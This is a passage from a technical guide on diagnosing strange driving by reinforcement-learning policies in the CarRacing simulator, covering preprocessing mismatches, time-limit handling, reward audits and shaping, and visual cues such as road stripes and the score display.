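Preprocessing must be the same in training and testing, but a mismatch often causes no error message. If the training code divides pixel values by 255 and the test code does not, the test image still has the right shape, but its pixel values are 255 times too large.

Frame skip, which means repeating each action for several frames, is also easy to get wrong. With a skip of four, a stack of four pictures covers 0.24 seconds instead of 0.06. If a policy is trained with the skip but tested without it, the car moves only a quarter as far between pictures at the same speed, so the policy may act as though the car were going much more slowly than it is.

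Converting the image to greyscale can make the road disappear. In the default colours, road and grass both have red and blue values of 102 and differ only in green, so code that keeps only the red channel, instead of taking a weighted average of all three, gives them the same shade.

Some mismatches come from the libraries. According to the Gymnasium notes, the resizing tool had a silent bug that affected two-dimensional images, which include greyscale images stored without a colour channel. The developers fixed it in January 2023. Another tool normalises observations using a running average and spread, and a later release added an option to freeze these statistics for testing. If they are reset before a test instead, their first values come from the zoomed-out opening frames.

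Hundal, Xiao and colleagues found that libraries also differ in how they fill a frame stack at the start of an episode (*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, 2025). Stable Baselines3 repeats the first frame, while Dopamine fills the gaps with zeros. A policy moved from one library to the other would get unfamiliar input for its first few decisions.

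Differences like these can add up. Hundal and colleagues tested five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three implementations beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to differences in the code. When they repeated an earlier study with another implementation of its algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. None of these experiments used CarRacing, but they are a good reason not to change libraries halfway through a diagnosis.

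Differential testing gives two programs the same input and compares the outputs. For CarRacing, the investigator can run one saved image through both the training code and the test code and subtract the results. Any nonzero difference needs an explanation. Since Gymnasium 0.28, a saved environment specification can also include the preprocessing steps, which makes mismatches less likely.

### When the time limit counts as an ending

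Mishandled truncation does its damage during training. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect target for the critic as

target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × V(next),

where V(next) is the critic's prediction for the next observation, and done is 1 after any ending, including the time limit. The correct target is

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next),

where terminated is 1 only if the task itself ended.

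Suppose a slow car is still finding new tiles when it reaches frame 1000 but touches none on that frame, and the critic predicts 100 points both before and after it. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is −0.1 + 99 = 98.9, close to the prediction. The incorrect target is −0.1, so an ordinary action seems to have lost about 100 points. With common PPO settings, 29% of that error still counts against the action taken 20 frames earlier.

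On a second lap over road that the car has already covered, the error has the opposite sign. A car that loses 0.1 points a frame indefinitely has a discounted return of −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10. If the critic predicts this accurately, the correct target matches the prediction, but the incorrect target is 9.9 points higher. The faulty code therefore reinforces whatever the car was doing on that lap when time ran out.

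The policy usually can't observe how much time is left, so it can't distinguish frames near the time limit from similar ones in the middle of an episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that the critic then receives conflicting targets for the same situation and learns an inaccurate average. With the correct target, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

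They also argued that a time limit can be a real part of the task, in which case reaching it should count as an ending and the policy should be told how much time is left. There is some case for treating CarRacing this way, since its score only covers 1000 frames. However, the simulator reports the limit as a truncation, and the standard picture doesn't show the time left.

The mistake used to be very common. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, another popular algorithm, handled truncation correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in these algorithms.

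Correct training code could still compute the wrong value target in CarRacing-v2, because that version reported a finished lap as a truncation. The code would then add the predicted value of further driving to the target, although there were no tiles left to collect. The same code computes a different target for a finished lap in v3.

Training on several tracks in parallel can cause another error. In *The Value of Autoresetting*, pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains that some environments reset in the same step in which an episode ends, so the next observation belongs to a new episode and the old episode's last picture is stored separately. Code that overlooks this takes the critic's prediction from the zoomed-out first picture of another track. Gymnasium 1.0 moved the reset to the following step, and version 1.1 let users choose between the two, so older training scripts may not match the current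 default.

Even the logged scores can be wrong. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proposed fix for a Gymnasium tool that reported incorrect episode statistics when resets happened in the same step.

### A checklist

The first seven checks use the existing policy or no policy at all, so they come before the two that concern the training code.

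1. Write down the versions of Gymnasium, Box2D, the drawing package and the training library, along with every setting and any local repair. Compare them with the versions used in training.
2. Run a scripted driver, a short program that reads the tile positions from the simulator and steers towards the next one. When it has touched every tile, the episode should terminate with a score of 1000 minus 0.1 per frame.
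3. Make the scripted driver leave the road to skip one tile. If the episode continues past the start line, the lap defect is present. Any other oddity that also affects the scripted driver probably doesn't come from the network.
4. Replay the recorded actions from a strange episode without the network. Once an unchanged replay gives the same path, change one thing at a time, such as the package version or lap_complete_percent. If an episode with 80% of the tiles covered continues past the start line at both 50% and 95%, the setting is not working.
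5. Send one fixed action at a time and check which way the car turns and whether it speeds up or slows down. In the five-action variant, get the car moving before testing the steering.
6. Put the same saved pictures through the training and test preprocessing and compare the numbers. Look at the result as a picture too, since both versions could contain the same mistake.
7. Recalculate the behaviour measure without the first 50 frames of each episode. If the behaviour disappears, the opening zoom or the way the frame stack is filled is a likely cause.
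8. Check the critic's targets at the end of episodes. After a termination, the target should equal the reward. After a truncation, it should also include the discounted prediction for the last picture of the same episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a short program for the first of these checks, but it uses a single done flag. If that flag also covers truncation, the program will approve the incorrect formula.
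9. Train with the same code on a few tiny tasks. *PufferLib* (2024) includes a set that is trivial for correct code and impossible for code with certain common bugs. One of them asks the policy to repeat a sequence after a delay, which tests whether its memory works. Each takes less than a minute on one processor core. If the code fails there, repair it and retrain the driving policy before looking for a subtler explanation.

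## Testing whether the reward explains the behaviour

If the software passes its checks, the next possible cause is the reward. A policy may drive oddly because odd driving earns more reward than the driving its developer wanted. A well-known case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a trained agent found an isolated lagoon and steered its boat in circles there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

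That particular loop can't happen in CarRacing, because each tile gives its reward only once. But the reward function has less obvious effects, and developers often add their own terms to it.

### The reward audit

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest comparing two returns. One is the return of the observed drive. The other is the return of the same drive, changed as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour. If the worse drive earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. In CarRacing, the audit could go like this:

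1. Replay the recorded actions up to the frame where the behaviour begins, so that both drives start from the same state.
2. Let the policy continue from there and record the rewards. Then go back to the same state and hand control to a person or a scripted driver.
3. Add up each set of rewards with the discount used in training. Use the rewards that the training code paid, including any caps and bonuses.
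4. If the policy samples its actions, repeat its drive many times and take the average.

With γ = 0.99, about nine seconds of driving is enough to calculate the discounted return, because later rewards add little to it. Knox and colleagues leave out the discount because they are judging the task itself. The discounted return matters more for explaining what a policy learned, because PPO trains the policy to increase it. Both returns are worth calculating, since they can rank behaviours differently.

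If the odd drive earns more, the reward is enough to explain it. If it earns less, the cause is more likely to be in the learning, the information or the control of the car. However, PPO improves a policy through small changes, so it can keep a poor habit if every small change to that habit earns less. A second comparison, with a drive only slightly different from the odd one, helps to detect this.

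### An audit of wrong-way driving

Suppose a car spins and ends up facing back along the road. The track has 300 tiles, the car normally completes a lap in 732 frames, as in the official example, and turning round takes 75 frames, which is a made-up figure.

Tiles pay in either direction. A car that carries on the wrong way earns nothing until it has driven back past the start, where it reaches the untouched tiles from the far end. If a car collects nothing for d frames and then drives normally, its discounted return is roughly

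136.6 × 0.99^d − 10.

The first number is the discounted value of touching tiles at the normal pace indefinitely, and the 10 is the time penalty. The table also accounts for the limited number of tiles left, but not for the time limit.

| Tiles covered before the spin | Return from turning round | Return from carrying on the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| 150 | 52.8 | −6.6 |
| 270 | 25.7 | −9.9 |

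Near the start of a lap, the reward is nearly the same in either direction. Halfway round, going the wrong way loses 59 points, so the reward cannot explain why a policy would do it. An investigator can therefore count how often the car sets off the wrong way at different points on the lap. If this is as common late in the lap as early, the policy may be unable to detect which way it had been going.

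### Tiles, time and the edge of the playfield

On a 300-tile track, a tile is worth 3.33 points, which is as much as the time penalty for 33 frames. The maximum number of extra frames a car should spend reaching a tile is very different from 33, and it depends on whether the official score or the training return is the measure.

Skipping a tile nearly always lowers the score, because a missed tile leaves the lap unfinished. Even a car that goes back for the tile and finishes only at frame 1000 scores 900, slightly more than the 896.7 it would score if it never touched the tile.

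Skipping a tile can increase the training return even if it saves only three frames. Suppose the car has 400 frames of driving left after a sharp bend. Taking the bend three frames more slowly delays every later tile, which lowers the return by 4.0 points at γ = 0.99, more than the tile's own reward. The extra time penalty from skipping comes so late in the lap that discounting reduces it to less than 0.2 points. So a policy that cuts a corner and misses a tile may be doing what training rewards, even though this lowers the score of a car at the official pace by 30 points. An experiment is still needed to confirm this calculation.

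At this discount, a car lost on the grass is penalised only 10 points for standing still forever, but 100 for leaving the playfield. If it has no chance of finding the road, it therefore does best to stand still.

If it has some chance p of finding the road, and would otherwise leave the playfield, moving is better when

126.6p − 100(1 − p) > −10,

which means p > 0.40. Here 126.6 is the discounted value of driving normally once back on the road. Knox and colleagues call such a break-even probability an indifference point. It depends on how well the policy drives. For a beginner that expects to break even on the road, the required chance is 90%. Sitting still can therefore be the better choice early in training, and a car that sits still gets no practice at returning to the road.

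These figures assume one decision per frame. The code in *Car Racing with PyTorch* also uses a discount of 0.99, but repeats each action for eight frames. At the original time penalty, a policy that stands still forever then loses 0.8 / 0.01 = 80 points instead of 10. An audit that applies the 0.99 discount per frame would therefore be wrong for a policy trained with this code.

### Capping the reward

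*Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation* recommends capping the reward at 1 per step. According to the developer, large rewards encourage high speeds, which make the car lose control in tight bends.

The arithmetic gives only limited support to this explanation. On a 300-tile track, a frame with one new tile normally pays 3.23 points and any other frame pays −0.1. With the cap, these become 1 and −0.1. As long as the car never touches two tiles in one frame, this is the same as

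capped reward = 0.33 × original reward − 0.067.

The cap shrinks the reward and adds a time penalty, so time counts three times as much relative to a tile. This should encourage speed if it has any effect. However, the cap reduces the incentive for speed when the car touches two tiles in one frame, because it replaces 6.57 points with 1. Touching two tiles at once is most likely on the inside of a sharp bend, where the tiles are shortest. Smaller rewards may also make training steadier, which would affect learning but not which driving is best.

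The cap can also discourage a lost car from moving, because it lowers the value of driving but leaves the exit penalty at 100. The car now needs a 67% chance of finding the road for moving to be worthwhile, up from 40%.

Where the code applies the cap also matters. Suppose it repeats each action for eight frames, adds up the rewards and caps the total at 1. A car at the official pace touches three or four tiles per decision but gets the same 1 point as a slow car that touches only one. The slow car takes longer to run out of tiles, so it collects 125 capped points over 1000 frames, while the fast car finishes its lap with about 92. The slow car's official score, however, is only 317. If a policy trained with this cap drives slowly, the reward is a likely cause.

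### Ending episodes early

To save computing time, the same developer recommends ending an episode when the car has been off the road too long, but setting the limit high enough to let the car recover.

*Car Racing with PyTorch* uses a stricter rule that ends the episode once the average reward over the last 100 frames falls to −0.1. A car going the wrong way over road it has already covered reaches that point after about two seconds without a new tile. Training therefore contains very little wrong-way driving and few late recoveries. If the test code omits the rule, the policy faces situations that were rare in training.

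Ending an episode early also reduces the penalty for being lost if the critic treats the ending as a termination. With a limit of 100 frames, a car sitting on the grass loses 6.3 points instead of 10. This difference is small compared with the value of getting back to the road, so the missing practice probably matters more.

The code also adds 100 points whenever the simulator signals the end of an episode. A finished lap therefore earns 100 extra points, and the penalty for leaving the playfield is cancelled, so leaving is better than sitting still on reward alone. The effect on training is harder to predict, because the critic's training target includes a predicted future value even after an episode has ended.

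These changes can distort test scores too. lerrytang (2020), in *Reward shaping not removed in evaluation in CarRacing-From-Pixels-PPO*, noticed that a project with the same changes reported scores above 1000. After removing the changes from the test code, lerrytang measured an average score of 820 over 100 episodes. The project's owner defended the extra 100 points by arguing that the simulator also deducts 100 for a finished lap. The official example contradicts this, since a finished lap scores 926.8.

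### Penalties for grass and bonuses for speed

*Car Racing with PyTorch* subtracts 0.05 points from a frame's reward if the average green value of the picture exceeds 185. In the default colours, a road running up the picture keeps the average well below 185, so the penalty applies only when the picture is almost all grass. A car can therefore drive along the verge without triggering it. The project owner in lerrytang's thread also suspected that the threshold was too high.

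A penalty based on the wheels would discourage driving on the verge, but it could create another problem. If the grass penalty is more than 0.9 points a frame, a car that stays on the grass forever loses over 100 discounted points at γ = 0.99. That is more than the 100-point penalty for leaving the playfield, so a car that cannot find its way back to the track does best to drive straight off the edge.

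Speed bonuses remain common. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) combines a bonus for speed with a reward for progress and penalties for slow driving and collisions. In CarRacing, a bonus that depends only on speed would reward driving the wrong way as much as driving the right way. It could also discourage finishing. With a hypothetical bonus of 0.5 points a frame, a car that has one tile left at frame 732 would earn 107 points by driving around until the time limit, but only 3.33 by touching the tile. A similar cause may explain why the highway policy crashed more as it learned to speed up.

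Rewards for safety can also cause odd driving. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a simulated driver to imitate people, with an additional reward for goals such as avoiding collisions. When they made the collision-avoidance reward too large, the driver turned repeatedly behind the car in front, using the extra friction to slow down sharply. Someone watching only the steering could mistake this for a control fault. The evidence is a single video with a short description, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the driver did this. In a separate experiment, a bonus for speed raised the average distance driven from 1124 to 1227, slightly more than the human driver's 1204.

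Some developers add a penalty to stop a trick like this. The reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), for the driving game Gran Turismo 7, includes a penalty to discourage the car from bouncing off barriers to change direction quickly.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping does not have to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards safely. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

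F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 5 when the car faces the right way and 0 when it faces backwards. Turning to face the right way adds 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 points and turning away subtracts 5, so a car that spins on the spot gains nothing overall. A plain bonus of 5 points for each turn to face the right way would reward the car for every rotation.

That mistake occurred in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The researchers rewarded the bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

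The proof depends on the extra rewards cancelling out. Over a whole drive, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the remainder depends only on where the car started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep their order. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other addition to the reward, apart from one that only rescales it, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

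The cancellation fails if the potential is not zero when an episode terminates. In the example, a car that leaves the playfield after 50 frames while facing the right way would keep 0.99⁵⁰ × 5 = 3.0 extra points. Setting the potential to zero at termination removes these points. The γ in the formula must also match the discount used in training.

A reward for distance along the track works similarly, because driving backwards cancels the reward gained by driving forwards. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári et al., 2025) uses such a reward, but also adds penalties for turning back and for making too little progress.

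The theorem applies to finished policies, not to how quickly a learner finds the best one. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms, adding this kind of shaping is the same as starting with different predictions of each action's return. A good potential gives the learner a head start, while a bad one initially misleads it. If training stops before the learner has corrected its predictions, shaping can change the resulting policy. The equivalence is not exact for PPO in CarRacing, which starts from a neural network with random weights, but PPO also stops short of the best policy, so safe shaping can still cause odd driving. If it does, the behaviour should fade with longer training.

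### Checks from research on driving

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for driving rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning. The table applies the checks to CarRacing and its common modifications.

| Check | Example in CarRacing |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A speed bonus rewards a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
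| Wrong order of preference | Covering half a lap and then leaving the playfield scores about 363, but staying parked scores −100 |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | A lost car gains from moving even with a 60% risk of leaving the playfield |
| Learnable loophole | Skipping a tile to save three frames raises the training return |
| Missing outcome | Smooth steering earns nothing |
| Outcome counted twice | A speed bonus repeats what the time penalty already encourages |
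| Trial-and-error design | A developer caps the reward after watching the car lose control |
| Incomplete description | A project gives its discount but not its frame skip |

Failing the second check matters less in a racing game than on a real road, but Knox and colleagues found the same problem in research on real driving. Of nine published rewards they could test, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The other two still gave driving a higher return than staying parked at some crash rates above the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. Thirteen of the 19 papers they reviewed used reward shaping, and all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error.

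*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating driving rewards, and described these checks as impractical to do by hand in complex traffic. CarRacing is much easier to check because it has no other cars and its reward has only a few terms.

It is also possible to turn the second check into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to say which of two drives is better, for many pairs of drives, and compare the answers with the returns. If there are no ties, the score is

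(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs).

For example, if the reward agrees with the person on 16 of 20 pairs, the score is 0.6. The calculation includes the discount, so an investigator can run it with both γ = 1 and γ = 0.99. A much lower score at 0.99 would suggest that the discount is causing the problem.

Some evidence suggests that seeing the score helps people choose better rewards. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the reward for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% if not. With so few participants, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

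### A human standard

An audit also needs an example of the driving the developer wanted. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, collected 200 CarRacing demonstrations from a researcher with a lot of practice at the task. The researcher touched every tile in every episode and scored 913.5 on average, which implies an average lap of 865 frames, or 17.3 seconds.

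A person driving cleanly can score about as well as good trained policies. If an odd policy averages 850, its odd behaviour is not helping it beat a careful human on the official score, although it may still raise the discounted return. If the policy averages 940, the odd behaviour might be part of what makes it fast. The human score of 913.5 comes from one person, so small differences from it mean little.

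Zhu and colleagues also let trained policies keep driving for 2000 steps after recording the score, to see how much of the track they covered. This separates policies that are merely slow from those that keep missing the same tiles.

### Predicting the effect of a different reward

It is easy to invent a reward-based explanation after the fact. Braking before a bend can be explained as protecting the reward from future tiles, and not braking can be explained as saving time. Because the reward can be used to explain either behaviour, a useful explanation must also predict how the behaviour will change when the policy is retrained with a different reward.

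Suppose we suspect that the policy misses tiles because skipping them raises the training return. The same calculation as before, again with 400 frames left on the lap, predicts how many frames a skip must save to raise the return.

| Training setup | Frames a skip must save |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.6 |
| Double the payment for every tile | 2.6 |
| Subtract 10 points for each tile left behind | 10.5 |
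| Raise the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 | 38 |

If the explanation is right, doubling the rewards should barely change the number of missed tiles, while the penalty should reduce it. Raising the discount factor should also reduce it, but that result would be harder to interpret, because the critic then has to predict much further ahead and may learn less well.

The retraining can follow the design used in the follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues. For each reward, they trained five seeds, took five saved policies from near the end of each run, and tested each policy for five episodes. This gives 125 episodes per reward, but from only five independent training runs. In CarRacing, the tests should use the original rules, without the extra reward terms.

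If doubling the rewards reduces missed tiles as much as the penalty does, reward size is probably affecting how well the policy learns. If none of the changes reduces missed tiles, the policy may be missing them because it cannot detect the bend in time or cannot control the car well enough to stay on the road.

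## What the picture leaves out and what it gives away

If neither the software nor the reward explains an odd behaviour, the policy may lack information it needs, or may rely on something that happens to be in the picture. In the wrong-way case in *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation*, the car recovers from a slide and then heads back the way it came. Both problems could be involved. The developer had cropped out the dashboard, converted the picture to greyscale and stacked four frames. The clip shows a weaker model than the published one, and the developer doesn't report how often the car did this.

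Four consecutive frames cover 0.06 seconds. Spinning and getting back to the road takes much longer, so by the time the car is back, the stack shows how fast it is moving and turning but not which way it was going before the spin. The camera turns with the car, and a road looks much the same from either end, so a policy that has learned to follow whatever road is in front of it will sometimes follow it in the wrong direction.

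The immediate penalty for driving the wrong way is small. Each wrong-way frame over covered road loses 0.1 points, and the frame it takes to drive back loses another 0.1. Suppose a car at the official pace turns round halfway through a 300-tile track and never corrects itself. It reaches the start at frame 732, then collects about 110 tiles from the far end before time runs out. It scores about 766, which looks like a mediocre episode, although the car spent 634 frames going the wrong way.

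### Faint stripes on the road

*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (2021) calls CarRacing partially observable because a single frame shows neither the car's direction nor its velocity. The simulator's source code complicates the claim about direction.

In the code that AUnicyclingProgrammer attached, untouched tiles come in three greys (102, 104 and 107 out of 255), which repeat in that order round the track. When the car touches a tile, the tile reverts to 102. The consequences described here are inferred from the code, not from an experiment.

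On untouched road, the tiles ahead of a car facing the right way get lighter in two small steps and then darken in one larger step. The order is reversed for a car facing backwards. Road the car has already covered has no stripes, so after a spin halfway round the lap, the correct direction is the one with stripes. The stripes also show progress, because they mark almost exactly the tiles that still give a reward. The match isn't perfect because the code recolours a tile before checking whether a wheel touched it, so the car's body could clear a tile's shade without earning the reward.

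A tile is about seven pixels long in the policy's picture, so the stripes survive the shrinking. They also survive the conversion to greyscale, but they are very faint. The largest difference in grey level between two tiles is 5, compared with about 60 between the road and the darker grass.

Some evidence suggests that a policy can learn to detect the stripes. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) used an evolutionary search to train a policy that first divides the picture into regions of similar colour. After 900 rounds, the policy separated the individual tiles. By round 1000 it was again treating the road as one region, and it averaged 910 points, so a policy can score above 900 without separating the tiles.

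An investigator can test whether a policy uses the stripes by changing the shading and counting how often the car drives off in the wrong direction from the same set of spun positions.

| Version of the road | Order of greys shows direction | Covered road looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | On untouched road | Yes |
| One grey for every tile | No | No |
| Touched tiles keep their shade | Everywhere | No |
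| Greys in random order | No | Yes |
| Greys in reverse order | Misleadingly, on untouched road | Yes |

If the policy goes the wrong way more often on a road with a single grey, it was using the stripes. The other versions help to separate the two cues. If the wrong-way rate doesn't change, the policy probably ignores the stripes, and the next step is to retrain it with the differences between the greys ten times as large. A lower rate after retraining would suggest that the policy needed a direction cue and that the original one was too faint to learn from.

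If the experimenter starts the car halfway round a fresh track, the road behind it is still untouched and striped. The experimenter also has to mark the earlier tiles as touched and recolour them, or the unchanged road will lack the cue under test.

### What memory adds

A policy with memory could remember its direction through a spin, though the classic memory experiment in CarRacing tested a more modest use of memory. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) compressed each picture into 32 numbers and gave them to a controller that computes each action from a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding the 256 numbers of a recurrent network's hidden state steadied the car's driving and raised its average score from 632 to 906.

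*Reproducing "World Models"* (Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan, 2018) found that the recurrent network did not need training. The agent scored 870 ± 120 when the network's weights were random and 860 ± 120 when they were trained.

In *Revisiting "Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution"*, Esteves and Melo varied more of the design. In the 2018 version, the compression step outputs a range for each of the 32 numbers and draws a random value from it. Esteves and Melo also tried using the average of the range, together with a simpler controller output. They tested each design with the dashboard visible and with it cropped out, as in the original.

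| Controller's input | Dashboard cropped | Dashboard visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no memory | 629 ± 102 | 813 ± 102 |
| Random draw, trained memory | 853 ± 83 | 881 ± 40 |
| Average, no memory | 826 ± 117 | 877 ± 44 |
| Average, untrained memory | 852 ± 110 | 886 ± 55 |
| Average, trained memory | 901 ± 43 | 920 ± 29 |

With the dashboard cropped, trained memory adds 224 points to the noisy design but only 75 to the other one, so some of the original improvement may have come from smoothing out noise that the compression step had added. With the dashboard visible, memory adds only 68 and 43 points respectively, presumably because the dashboard already shows the car's speed and rotation. Another variant, whose compression step trained partly on pictures from an expert driver, averaged 906 ± 51 without memory when the dashboard was visible.

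Stacking four consecutive frames worked about as well as the recurrent network, averaging 900 ± 54. When three frames were skipped between each pair, the stack covered 0.24 seconds, but the average fell to 734 ± 159. Covering more time therefore would not obviously fix wrong-way driving, and even 0.24 seconds is shorter than most spins.

These results are all average scores. They show that knowing about recent motion helps with ordinary driving, but no experiment measured whether memory helps a car choose the right direction after a spin.

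### The dashboard and the printed score

The dashboard, by contrast, can supply more information than the developer intended. By a calculation from the source code, the speed bar is about two pixels wide and three high at the official pace on a 300-tile track, and the digits of the score are at most five pixels high. A person would struggle to read the digits, but a network can use them as long as the brightness of a few pixels changes in a regular way.

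The score could be a strong cue to wrong-way driving. Over the four frames of a stack, a car at the official pace touches about 1.2 new tiles and its score rises by about 4 points. If the car is driving back over covered road, its score falls by 0.3. A policy that could detect changes in the last digit would have an almost immediate signal that the car was no longer making progress. The wrong-way policy's developer cropped out the dashboard, which removed this cue along with the clutter.

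The score is even more useful to the critic, because a high score means few tiles are left to collect. If the critic and the policy share their early layers, training the critic could make those layers respond to the score digits, and the policy would then receive that information too.

Relying on a score display can hurt a policy's performance. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the character runs sideways, and tested them on 11 new levels. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, picked out the timer and scoreboard, as well as background objects such as clouds. They then trained a policy given only the scoreboard, with no view of the character or the ground, and it still reached the training target of 5,000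 points.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised one network's average on the new levels from 1052 to 1141 and another's from 1130 to 1250, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. In this kind of failure, called observational overfitting, a policy depends on features of the picture that have nothing to do with how the task works.

They also explain why training doesn't prevent it, using a simple linear control problem. Suppose one part of the observation, x, looks the same in every level, and another part, y, changes from level to level. In a single training level, both contain enough information to work out the best action, so kx = my = best action for some weights k and m. Then the policy

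action = α × kx + (1 − α) × my

is equally good in training for any value of α. In a new level, my gives the wrong answer, and only α = 1 is safe. The training reward can't distinguish between these policies.

Sonic's levels are fixed, so the timer indicates roughly where the character is and which obstacle comes next. CarRacing normally generates a new track for every episode, so the score indicates how much of the lap is done but not which way the next bend goes. The same failure is therefore less likely in CarRacing, but it becomes much more plausible if a developer trains on one track or a handful, because the score can then indicate where the car is and which bend comes next.

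A network may not use a score even when it is visible. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks trained to predict rewards in Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the network responded mostly to the ball, even though the score was on the screen. The paper still recommends removing the score display when testing such networks.

### When more information makes driving worse

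Accurate, relevant information in the picture can also make a policy drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road instead, and drives well.

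That example is an illustration, but they tested the same idea by printing a symbol for the previous action on the screen of three Atari games. In *Pong*, networks trained with the symbol were better at predicting an expert's actions on recordings they had not seen, but scored lower when they played. They also point to an earlier driving study in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
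|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 ± 5.7 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The network with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The difference in distance is a clearer result than the collision counts, which vary a lot. The network may have been copying its past actions, which would explain both the better prediction and the worse driving, but the table alone isn't enough to establish this.

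*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this version of the problem, in which a network that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. CarRacing's steering bar could encourage the same habit because it shows the angle of a front wheel, which reflects recent steering commands. Speed can cause a related problem. A stopped car in a recording usually stays stopped in the next frame, so a network that can see its speed may learn never to set off.

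All of this evidence comes from imitation learning, so it applies less directly to a policy trained with PPO. A PPO policy trains on its own driving. If it braked only when a brake light was already on, it would run off the road and lose reward, and training would tend to correct the behaviour. CarRacing policies that learn from demonstrations don't get this correction. A PPO policy can still fail if it relies on a cue that is reliable throughout training but changes in use.

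Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work that attributes these failures to the difference between the recorded situations and those the network's own actions lead to, rather than to confusion about causes. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved under either diagnosis, because each known case has needed its own fix. In their own case, a robot controller, they removed the misleading input. The dispute matters little at first to someone diagnosing a CarRacing policy, since under both explanations changing the suspect input should change the driving.

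### Changing one input at a time

Painting over an indicator to test whether a policy uses it can be misleading in CarRacing. The dashboard is black, and the simulator leaves out a bar when its value is almost zero, so a speed bar painted black looks the same as that of a parked car. If the policy then accelerates, it may be reacting sensibly to a false reading. The simulator always prints a score, so the policy has never seen an image without one, and any change in its driving when the score is painted over could be a reaction to the unfamiliar image.

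It is better to replace an indicator with a believable value. The investigator can freeze the speed bar at a typical speed, or print the score from another point in the lap, without changing the car's real speed or score. Each indicator then looks normal, although the combination may still be strange, such as a high speed reading with frames that show a slow car. As a control, the investigator can change a similar number of pixels in an unused part of the dashboard. If that disturbs the driving just as much, the original result is only weak evidence that the policy uses the indicator.

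These tests work on saved pictures as well as in live driving. With saved pictures, the investigator compares the policy's actions before and after the change, so small effects are easier to detect. Live driving shows whether those effects are large enough to explain the behaviour. Suppose a false score changes the steering by 0.01 on average and has no effect on the wrong-way rate. Then the policy responds to the score, but the score doesn't explain why the car drives the wrong way.

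Retraining with an indicator covered from the start, as in the Sonic experiment, avoids showing the policy an unfamiliar picture. However, it produces a new policy, so it shows what a policy can learn without the indicator, not what the old policy was using.

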